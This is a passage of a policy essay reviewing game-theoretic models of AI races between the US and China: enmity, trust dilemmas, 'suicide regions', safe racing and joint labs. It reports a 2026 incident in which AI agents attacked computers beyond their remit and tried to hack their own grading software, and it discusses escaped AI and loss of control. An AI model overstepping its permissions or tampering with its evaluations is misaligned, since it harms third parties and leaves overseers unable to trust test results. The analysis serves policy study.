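*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which started much of the formal work on AI races, models how carefully competitors race rather than whether they race. Several teams each try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works as intended with probability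 0.7 and causes a disaster otherwise.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values of e above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

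Enmity in this sense already includes the size of the catastrophe, because it is the difference in payoff between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. In the worked example at k = 1, those differences are 60 and 130, so e is 0.46. At k = 3, e rises to 0.82. If the payoff from disaster were −1,000 and k were 1, e would be only 0.06. In the model, a worse shared disaster lowers enmity, just as better relations between the teams would.

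Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases, in which the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Suppose there are two teams and differences in capability can matter as much as differences in safety. If e is 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster when the teams know nobody's capability, and 67 per cent in the other two cases. If e is 0.5, the chance is zero when the teams know nobody's capability, 56 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when each knows everybody's.

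Teams take fewer risks when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and none when the two teams are level. "Racing to the Precipice" suggested in 2013 that AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, since organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

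Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a more hopeful result about information. In their model, states build a dangerous military technology and trade safety against performance, as Armstrong's teams do, but the model also varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, because the one behind may give up, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

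The two results can be reconciled because Armstrong's model describes an extremely decisive race, in which the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Whether it helps for Washington and Beijing to know more about each other's laboratories therefore depends on whether a month's lead would decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, so better information could correct that mistake.

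Armstrong's model has a serious limit as a test of whether shared risk overrides competition. A team can choose complete safety, but it cannot leave the race or agree with the others to stop. The model can therefore show that fear of disaster makes competitors more careful, which happens when e is low, but it cannot show that fear ends the competition.

### The state that is behind

Rivals are rarely equally advanced, and several models suggest that the leader and the laggard will react differently to the same danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state will deploy a new technology before learning how to reduce its risks. The shared risks include accidental escalation of a crisis and uncontrolled spread of the technology. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not use the risky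 technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are highly hostile, the laggard may use it while still behind.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a companion paper, looks for a bargain that both sides would keep without outside enforcement. The laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't use it for weapons. When the rewards of supremacy are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. The bargain addresses concern about relative gains directly by compensating the laggard for staying behind, rather than relying on fear of catastrophe to outweigh that concern.

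*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assigns numbers to the leader's and laggard's choices. Each state can race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system as safe as possible. A state that races against a pausing rival improves its odds of winning. The key variable, C, is the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do to each state, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely.

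Suppose two equal states are in a contest where the winner gains everything, and both are fairly confident that superintelligence is possible. By the paper's formulas, they race if C is below about 1.6, face a trust dilemma if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and each pause whatever the other does if it is above 8.9. These are the same three games as in the worked example. If the winner's advantage is 30 per cent smaller, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the states are less sure what it would take to build superintelligence, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

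A clear lead produces a fourth outcome, which the paper calls "subversion". If C is 2 and the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time when both sides make the same choice, the frontrunner pauses even though it expects the laggard to race. Pausing lowers its chance of winning to 62 per cent but avoids the risk of a catastrophe from its own system. The laggard fears the same catastrophe but races anyway, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38 per cent.

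In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a weak laggard has little to lose by gambling, because it would almost certainly lose if it played safe. The model may overstate the laggard's chances, though, since it gives a large boost for cutting corners. By contrast, Stafford and colleagues expect weakness to keep a laggard cautious. Neither paper settles how China would behave if it fell far behind the United States, or the reverse.

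In this model, a "moratorium" is a slower and more careful contest, not a lasting ban. If both states pause, one of them still eventually wins safely, and its rival gets whatever the winner's advantage leaves over. A state might accept such a pause because it still hopes to win. A lasting ban would offer neither side a victory, so a frontrunner would have more reason to resist it.

### The case for a trust dilemma

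Among these models, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the strongest claim for cooperation. They share two assumptions with advocates of an American race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including the ability to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are rational, understand this advantage, and care most about their own survival.

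Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions hold, racing is dangerous in three ways. A rival that foresees its own defeat may attack before the project is finished. The developer may lose control of its system. Even if it keeps control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that it would be worse and more likely if the advantage from the system were decisive. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its makers if it escaped. Its abilities would also have to grow very quickly to give a decisive lead before rivals caught up, leaving little time to develop methods of control.

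This is an important challenge to the worked example, which treats the size of the prize (G) and the risk of catastrophe (q) as independent. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a government can't raise its estimate of G without also raising its estimate of q. The link is plausible, but a government could believe its engineers had solved the control problem and still expect an enormous advantage.

Their second assumption matters more. A state that wants only to survive gains nothing by racing alone and winning, because it was already safe when both sides held back. In the worked example, this would bring the value of such a victory close to zero, so almost any risk would deter a state from racing alone. But such a state would still fear defeat and would race if its rival did, which creates a trust dilemma. Only a much larger risk would deter a government that also wanted dominance for its own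 sake, or wanted the money.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a shared danger may not be enough to stop a race. They imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system instead, with results it considers equally bad. A government that puts national survival first will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. By the same reasoning, it would stop if it thought the chance of China going ahead was under 10 per cent, so its choice depends on what it believes about China.

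They answer that a state can hold back without being nearly certain that its rival will too. It only has to think this likely enough, and they argue that the confidence it needs falls as joint restraint becomes more attractive compared with a joint race. Verification could then be far from perfect. In their illustrative payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. This reading of the table fits their description, whereas the usual reading, with the row player's payoff first, would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will.

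The trust dilemma in the worked example requires 83 per cent confidence that the rival will hold back, even though joint restraint is far better there than a joint race, at 0 against −35. The required confidence depends on how much a state would lose by holding back while its rival raced, compared with how much it would lose by racing while its rival held back. The gap between joint restraint and a joint race therefore does not determine it alone. In Katzke and Futerman's table the second loss is eight times the first, and in the worked example it is a fifth of the first. Katzke and Futerman are right that a trust dilemma can tolerate some doubt, but how much depends on numbers that their argument does not establish.

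### The "suicide region"

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes Washington and Beijing as trapped in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but build it anyway because each is more afraid that the other will build it first. The argument comes from a model by the finance researcher David Tan.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that could each deploy AGI at any moment. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader collects a prize, V, of which the follower may get a share, S. Otherwise there is a global disaster that costs each side D. The two payoffs are:

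Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each state wants to deploy first whenever the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out. A state should therefore try to go first if V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), whatever the size of D.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, a disaster would cost each side 100, the chance of disaster is 25 per cent and the winner takes the whole prize. Each state wants to deploy before its rival if the prize is worth more than about 13, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 47. Between those values, each state races to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the disaster would cost 1,000, states still race once the prize exceeds about 13, but deploying has a positive expected value only above about 347. A bigger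 catastrophe therefore does not stop the race, and it widens the range of prizes for which both sides expect a loss.

Tan uses the same algebra to explain why nuclear weapons were different. A state that refrained from a nuclear first strike kept the peace, so its payoff for waiting was zero, with no share of the disaster included. The cost of nuclear war therefore counted fully against striking first. With AGI, in his model, waiting protects nobody, because the rival's system can ruin everyone. He also concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightened governments without destroying them, would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise their estimate of D, which has no effect on who wants to go first.

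The loss from a catastrophe also cancels out in the worked example. With q at 25 per cent, racing alone is worth −2.5 and letting the rival race alone is worth −47.5, a difference of 45. If the loss were 1,000, the values would be −227.5 and −272.5, and the difference would still be 45. A state that must choose between these two options should therefore race, however large the loss.

### Why the two models disagree

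Tan compares leading with following, but never with a world in which neither state deploys. With the same numbers and q at 25 per cent, racing alone is worth −2.5 and joint restraint is worth 0, so a state that could count on its rival to hold back would do so too. In Tan's suicide region the leader expects a loss by definition, so if a state loses nothing when neither deploys, it would prefer that outcome to deploying alone. Adding that outcome to Tan's payoffs turns his suicide region into a trust dilemma.

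Tan makes this choice deliberately. He says his model applies once the race is under way, when the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Katzke and Futerman treat the rival's restraint as something each state can expect, encourage and check. Tan disagrees with them about whether the rival might still hold back, and much less about how bad the catastrophe would be.

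*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models two states that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Being first to AGI is worth A and being second is worth B. If either state accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A state that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but the slower state still has a chance x of getting there first.

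Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 per cent. If both states keep to the baseline, each can expect 60. A state that accelerates alone can expect 84 − c, so it gains only when c is below 24. When c is above 24, joint restraint is stable, as Katzke and Futerman argue. But if its rival is already accelerating, a state can expect 60 − c if it joins in and 36 − c if it stays slow. Joining in is better by 24 whatever c is, as Tan argues. The danger can therefore deter a state only if it expects its rival to hold back.

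Abraham and colleagues also let the choice repeat until AGI arrives, with returns from ordinary progress shrinking each round. With the same numbers and c = 10, cheating in the final race brings a net gain of 14. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, states that choose one pace and stick to it can sustain restraint only if steady progress yields at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 14. Restraint that seems sensible when AGI is distant can therefore collapse as it approaches. Threatening to retaliate by accelerating permanently can help while many rounds remain, if each side can detect cheating.

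One feature of Tan's model makes the race look more hopeless than it may be. The model assumes that a state adds no risk by racing when its rival is already racing. In the worked example, however, joining the race raises the risk from 25 to 35 per cent. If the loss from a catastrophe exceeded 225, that added risk would outweigh the fear of defeat, and the state would hold back even while its rival raced. The size of the catastrophe has no effect on this choice only if a second racer adds no risk.

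The other is that the loser gets almost nothing. If the follower received 40 per cent of the prize, the suicide region in the earlier calculation would shrink from 13–47 to about 67–78. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, write about companies, but their doubts about this picture apply to states too. They consider the case for a definite finishing line speculative and suggest that AI development may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead. They also note that later entrants sometimes do better by copying the pioneer and learning from its mistakes. Fearon's doubts about whether an AI lead could overcome a nuclear deterrent are another reason to question whether the loser would get almost nothing.

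Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first would make the leader post a large sum in advance and forfeit it if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. He calculates that the sum must equal twice the cost of the disaster to one side to bring a state's incentives fully into line with the common good, and he concedes that nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe. The second is a treaty to share the prize, of which the follower would need about 42 per cent in the numerical example. At that point the states have largely stopped competing for relative gains, but because of the treaty rather than the shared danger.

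### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Most of these models give both states the same estimate of the danger, but real governments may well disagree about it. Suppose one state in the worked example thinks a race by one state alone carries a 25 per cent risk and the other thinks it carries 5 per cent. Both believe a two-sided race would add ten percentage points, and k is 1 for each.

The worried state would hold back if its rival did, but the relaxed state races either way. It values racing alone at 23.5, so it races if the worried state holds back. If the worried state races, the relaxed state values joining in at −15 and staying out at −33.5, so it still races. Knowing this, the worried state must choose between −35 for racing and −47.5 for standing aside, so it races too. Joint restraint fails because one side was not frightened enough. If the worried state instead put the risk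 of a two-sided race at 50 per cent, it would stand aside while its rival raced alone, and cooperation would still fail.

This example is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that states could establish trust largely by showing each other that they are rational, since a rational state has no reason to break the agreement. Both states here are rational, but the relaxed one breaks the agreement because it estimates the risk differently. If an inspector confirmed that this state was rational, that would only show that it intended to race.

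Tan considers a state that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. The loss from disaster no longer cancels out of its decision, because it thinks disaster is less likely if it goes first. Suppose it gives its own system a 75 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's a 60 per cent chance, with a loss of 100 from disaster and 10 from deployment. Going first then looks worthwhile even if the AI has no economic or military value, because it stops the rival from deploying a less safe one. A worse disaster strengthens the incentive to go first. When both states think this way, their fear of the same catastrophe makes each of them race harder.

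*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and Abraham and colleagues both suggest including differing beliefs in later models. In the worked example, the worried state could rescue the agreement by persuading its rival that the risk of a lone race is above 23 per cent, or by attaching a penalty for cheating larger than the 23.5 the rival hopes to gain. The penalty would work even on a government that thought loss of control was impossible, whereas persuasion requires the rival to change its mind about its own laboratories.

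## Whether a leader that makes its own AI safe still needs rivals to cooperate

A government that can neither persuade its rival that AI is dangerous nor punish it for racing can instead try safe racing, which means staying ahead and using part of its lead to make its own AI safe. If this works, the state can remove the danger without an agreement with its rivals, and the shared risk of catastrophe becomes a reason to compete harder.

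### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes the best-known case that a large lead gives a country time to make its AI safe. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a country a couple of years behind would be defenceless. He also expects serious safety problems while AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. The developer might then need to stop for six months, or move a large share of its computing power from making the system more capable to making it controllable. A country with a two-year lead could use some of it this way. With a two-month lead, Aschenbrenner thinks the United States would almost certainly not slow down, for fear that China would reach superintelligence first.

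Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. Under the arms control of the 1980s, each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He argues that an AI treaty would be more like disarmament to almost nothing, where a secret crash programme could give the cheater an overwhelming advantage.

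Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a related argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Katzke and Futerman quote. He wanted a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic warns that companies in a close race would release models without proper testing, and that governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these controls would hold back, so it has a commercial interest in the policy.

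In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for slower AI development. AI had begun to help build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. Now he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

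Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. But Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he would not let American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, and that he wants tighter chip controls to widen that lead over the next three to five years. He therefore asks for cooperation at home first and treats the lead over China as the time available for it.

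Safe racing can replace cooperation between rivals only if five conditions hold:

1. The leader can tell whether its own system is safe.
2. Its lead is long enough, and it spends the lead on safety.
3. Followers do not soon build an unsafe system.
4. If a follower does build one, the leader can stop it or withstand it.
5. Rivals do not attack before the leader has finished.

### Whether the leader can tell that its system is safe

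Extra months help only if researchers can use them to find out whether the system will stay under control. The OpenAI incident is discouraging because the agents also tried to hack the software grading their performance. If a system interferes with its own tests, a good result may mean either that it is safe or that it has learned to pass them. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

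His outside evaluators would help with part of this problem, since they could report a company that skipped a test or hid a failure under pressure to release a product. They would have more trouble with a system that passes every test the company knows how to run, because they would rely on much the same tests.

A country that wrongly believes it has made its AI safe could end up worse off than if it had never tried to race safely. It will use the system in its army and economy, whereas a government that knows its system is unreliable has a reason to keep it contained. In Tan's model, a state that trusts its own system more than its rival's races harder, which suggests that misplaced confidence would also make a government less willing to negotiate.

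### How long the lead is

Current estimates of the American lead over China are well under two years. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that Chinese models are on average about seven months behind the American frontier. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so the article adds about two months to the lead.

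ChinaTalk also describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. But the institute thinks Chinese companies recover about six and a half months of that through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

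Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. A lead of about nine months would cover three-quarters of one year but less than half of two. To get the rest, the United States would have to widen the lead or persuade China to slow down too. Aschenbrenner adds that the lead depends on the security of American laboratories, because it could disappear at once if China stole the finished system or the methods for building it.

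ChinaTalk is more optimistic, arguing that slowing down may not shrink the lead month for month. Chinese companies learn from American models, buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and use techniques that American companies have already proved. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This is a good answer to the fear that China would overtake the United States. But a company that delays a release can still run the model internally, where a loss of control could begin, so the delay does not give researchers more time before they create a dangerous system.

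Slowing development would shorten the lead, though perhaps by less than people expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling adds the same amount, then one doubling adds a little over three months. American laboratories could therefore move half their computing power to safety research and lose roughly three months. They could easily accept that loss with a 13-month lead, but much less easily with a seven-month one.

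Milder measures would cost far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates have asked for would cost the United States perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with its tenfold advantage in computing power. That makes it hard to argue that ordinary safety regulation would cause the United States to lose to China. The estimate is less relevant to the six-month stop that Aschenbrenner thinks the country might need.

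### Whether the leader would spend it

The United States leads China as a country, but individual companies decide how fast to build. A company seven months ahead of its Chinese competitors may be only weeks ahead of another American one, and it can't devote seven months to safety if its nearest competitor will pass it in that time. For this reason, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, though he admits that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

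Aschenbrenner's solution is a government project that he expected the leading laboratories to merge into, more or less voluntarily, by 2027 or 2028. This would remove competition between American companies, but the project would answer to officials who had created it to beat China. They would have to decide that a six-month delay was justified while their military advisers described what could happen in those six months.

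A longer lead makes it easier for a government to use some of that lead for safety work, which is the strongest point in favour of safe racing. But neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei shows that a government would do so. Both expect a lead in AI to bring large economic and military benefits, and a leader that wants those benefits has a reason to extend a seven-month lead to 12 months before using any of it for safety.

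### Why the follower's system matters

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it, but public goods differ in whose effort counts. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island whose residents each maintain a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful resident. He called this a weakest-link good. When several gun crews shoot at one incoming missile, only the most accurate shot matters, and he called that a best-shot good.

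Scott Barrett, another economist, applied the distinction to international problems. One capable country could deflect an asteroid and save all the others, but smallpox could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it.

Safe racing treats AI safety as a best-shot good, which the leader can provide for everyone. But if any escaped system could ruin every country, AI safety looks more like the sea wall. Suppose the leader has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of its system, the follower has a 20 per cent chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance that neither loses control is 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784, which leaves a 21.6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

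| | Leader's risk | Follower's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck-and-neck race | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Safe racing | 2% | 20% | 21.6% |
| Safe racing with a perfectly safe leader | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Follower halves its risk | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Follower is as careful as the leader | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In this example, safe racing lowers the total risk from 36 to 21.6 per cent, because the leader uses its lead to cut its own risk from 20 to 2 per cent. Further work on its own system would then achieve little. Making that system perfectly safe would remove another 1.6 percentage points, while halving the follower's risk would remove 9.8.

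The risk also grows with the number of followers. If three of them each ran a 20 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 50 per cent, however careful the leader was. Anthropic points out that Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to download, and that users can then remove the safeguards. Aschenbrenner worries that North Korea or Iran could steal an American system.

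The 20 per cent is an invented number, and there is little evidence about real followers. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. This shows that the DeepSeek model is poorly protected against misuse, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to escape control.

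Amodei warns that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?*, 2026), and he offers this as a reason to stop China from taking the lead. But a Chinese laboratory that would run those risks in the lead would presumably also run them as a follower, when it reached the same level about seven months later. A permanent American lead would then delay the danger without removing it.

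Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control but assuming that it will obey Beijing. The passage he quotes does not quite support this, since Amodei first mentions China losing control of its AI and then mentions Chinese military domination. The more serious problem is that staying ahead of China protects better against domination than against loss of control.

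ChinaTalk describes how Chinese companies learn from American ones. If they depend on American advances, an American sprint would also let a less careful laboratory build a dangerous system sooner, while American restraint would delay this even if China promised nothing. Amodei's call for a slower pace therefore deals with the risk from a follower better than Aschenbrenner's plan does, at least until the follower no longer needs the leader's advances.

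### Stopping or withstanding an unsafe system

A leader could still make AI safety a best-shot good if its own system could prevent or contain everyone else's accidents. In the example, defences with an even chance of stopping the follower's runaway system would reduce the total risk from 21.6 to 11.8 per cent, the same as halving the follower's risk. The benefit depends on how good those defences are and whether they are ready before the follower's system is.

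There is some evidence that a lead helps with defence. Anthropic gave a few partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The company reports that the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A leader that found and repaired flaws before followers could exploit them would leave a runaway system fewer ways to spread.

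But an escaped AI could copy itself to any computer with an unrepaired security flaw, including those in countries that distrust the leader's software or never receive it. Defence on the internet therefore depends on the least secure computers, and the leader would need other countries to cooperate in securing them.

Aschenbrenner puts more weight on stopping unsafe projects by force or pressure. He wants the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", and cites the campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons as the only approach that has worked. American power helped keep many countries from building nuclear weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union in 1949 or China in 1964, although the United States was far ahead of both. The precedent therefore fails for China, which matters most because it is now the closest follower in AI.

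He could reply that superintelligence would give the United States an advantage it lacked in 1949. He thinks it could find hidden submarines, sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces with swarms of tiny drones and shoot down whatever was left. Fearon doubts that an AI lead could disarm a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, the leader, however far ahead it is, cannot safely force China to shut down a dangerous project and needs China's consent.

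Aschenbrenner's plan ends with an agreement. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for common safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. Anthropic similarly believes that talks with China on safety will go best when the United States is far ahead. Both therefore accept that the follower's conduct matters, and they disagree with people who want a treaty now mainly about when to negotiate and from what position.

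Waiting depends on the follower accepting defeat. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. In Stafford and Trager's model, too, a bargain between leader and laggard can fail when the gap is too large. Aschenbrenner expects China to sign because it would have no other choice, but a nuclear-armed government might refuse, or sign and cheat.

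Amodei seems to expect less from an agreement. According to Kumari, he thinks a deal with China would need strong verification, or would have to be narrow enough that cheating gave neither side an existential military advantage. He starts with bans on particular dangerous uses, then moves up to tests for acute risks, a global standards body, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He thinks a broad limit on the pace of development would be much harder, because the reward for cheating would be enormous. The agreements he thinks most achievable are therefore mostly narrow, and would do little to slow a follower determined to catch up.

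### Attack before the leader has finished

Safe racing also depends on rivals letting the leader finish. Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous" early on, because a country that fell behind would have only a short time to disable the leader's computers before losing for good. He notes that many analysts expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, at about the time he expects AGI.

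Katzke and Futerman see three ways for a country to race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, it might keep the project secret, or its rivals might think they could still win. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy nearly impossible for such a large project, and racing seems necessary only if rivals do understand what superintelligence would mean. That leaves a close race, in which both sides think they could win. But a close race leaves no time for safety, and the long lead a country needs to make its system safer could make its rivals more likely to attack it.

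Bauschard makes a similar point about Chinese perceptions, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Beijing has noticed the strategy. Mint reports that after Amodei's September essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said "threat narratives" would make cooperation on AI harder, and the state-run *Global Times* called the idea of containing China's AI an "unrealistic delusion".

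The critique *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a national contest for survival helps to create the contest. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that governments in the twentieth century failed to eliminate threats to humanity because they came to treat those threats as matters of national security. An official who reads that a lead of months could be permanent may gain a new reason to race. But the rivalry doesn't depend on such essays, since both governments had reasons to want a lead in AI before Aschenbrenner wrote his essay.

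The danger of attack is smaller if an AI lead is less decisive than Aschenbrenner believes. Anthropic says there may be no finishing line, only a continuing contest for advantage, and Fearon thinks a country with nuclear weapons could safely fall behind. If either is right, China has less reason to strike, but the leader is also less likely to be able to force a follower to shut down an unsafe project. Safe racing works best if the lead is strong enough to control a nuclear-armed rival but does not frighten that rival while the lead is growing, and it is hard to see how a government could arrange both.

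### Giving safety methods away

If the total risk depends mostly on the follower, the leader could help the follower be careful. It could publish what it learns about keeping AI under control, as American officials did with some ideas for preventing nuclear accidents. The leader would benefit even if the follower gave nothing in return.

But some safety methods also make AI more useful. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and that technique made chatbots good enough to sell. A method that gets AI systems to follow instructions reliably would be useful in both Chinese hospitals and Chinese drones. The leader would have to decide for each method whether reducing accidents was worth helping its rival.

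*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares the risks of cooperating in four areas of safety research. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon are among the harder things to share, because a detailed test has to contain some of the dangerous knowledge, which could leak to the partner. A common procedure for reporting accidents would reveal much less, and so might a way of checking that a system still accepts correction. But the safest things to share may also do the least to reduce the follower's risk.

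A follower also has to use the safety methods it is given. Aschenbrenner thinks safety could require six months of delay or a large share of a developer's computing power, and sharing methods provides neither the time nor the computing power. A follower that is already behind and short of chips would find these harder to give up than the leader would. Sharing methods would help most if the follower wanted to be careful but did not know how, and would do little if it was in too much of a hurry to use methods it already knew.

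### Giving the model away

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that rivals share the AI itself. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up medicines, inventions and wealth, which they think rules out disarmament. But software costs almost nothing to copy, so a leader could let its rival catch up at any time by handing over its best model. If both always had the same model, neither could win the race, and neither would have much reason to cut corners.

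A country could share an inferior model and secretly keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American company and a leading Chinese one into a joint laboratory with the best researchers and the most computing power in the world. The laboratory would build one basic model and adapt it for each country. The two governments would also split the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because a country with thousands of times fewer copies of the same model would still be far weaker.

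If a single careful joint laboratory with a 2 per cent risk replaced both national projects, the total risk would fall from 21.6 to 2 per cent. Even a much less careful joint laboratory, with a 10 per cent risk, would leave the world safer than safe racing would. The main new danger is that both countries would depend on the same system, so a hidden flaw would affect both at once, with no independent system to fall back on.

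But the leading country would have to give up the most under the proposal. Goldstein and Salib write that peace requires only "giving up a shot at ruling the world", which is the chance a state concerned with relative position would least want to lose. American laboratories would also have to give up most of their advantage in computing power, which ChinaTalk puts at about 16 to 1. A government that believed it could win safely would see little reason to accept.

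The joint laboratory does not entirely solve the problem of trust either. It protects both countries only while it stays ahead of every other project, including any that one of them runs in secret, so each government would still need to know what the other was doing with its remaining chips and researchers. If one of them ran a secret project with a 20 per cent risk beside a joint laboratory with a 2 per cent risk, the total risk would be back at 21.6 per cent.

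## Laboratory games and crisis simulations

Game theorists can work out what a rational state should do when rivals face a common disaster, but people often play games differently than they expect. Some researchers have tested this by giving volunteers money and a shared risk of losing it. Others run simulations in which people act as governments and AI companies.

### Groups that can lose everything together

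In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether students would pay to prevent a common loss. Each student in a group of six started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the students kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent. Ten groups played at each probability.

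A fair share was €20, which left each member with the other €20. The table compares this with what a member could expect to keep if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing the money | Expected savings if nobody pays | Savings if everyone pays a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
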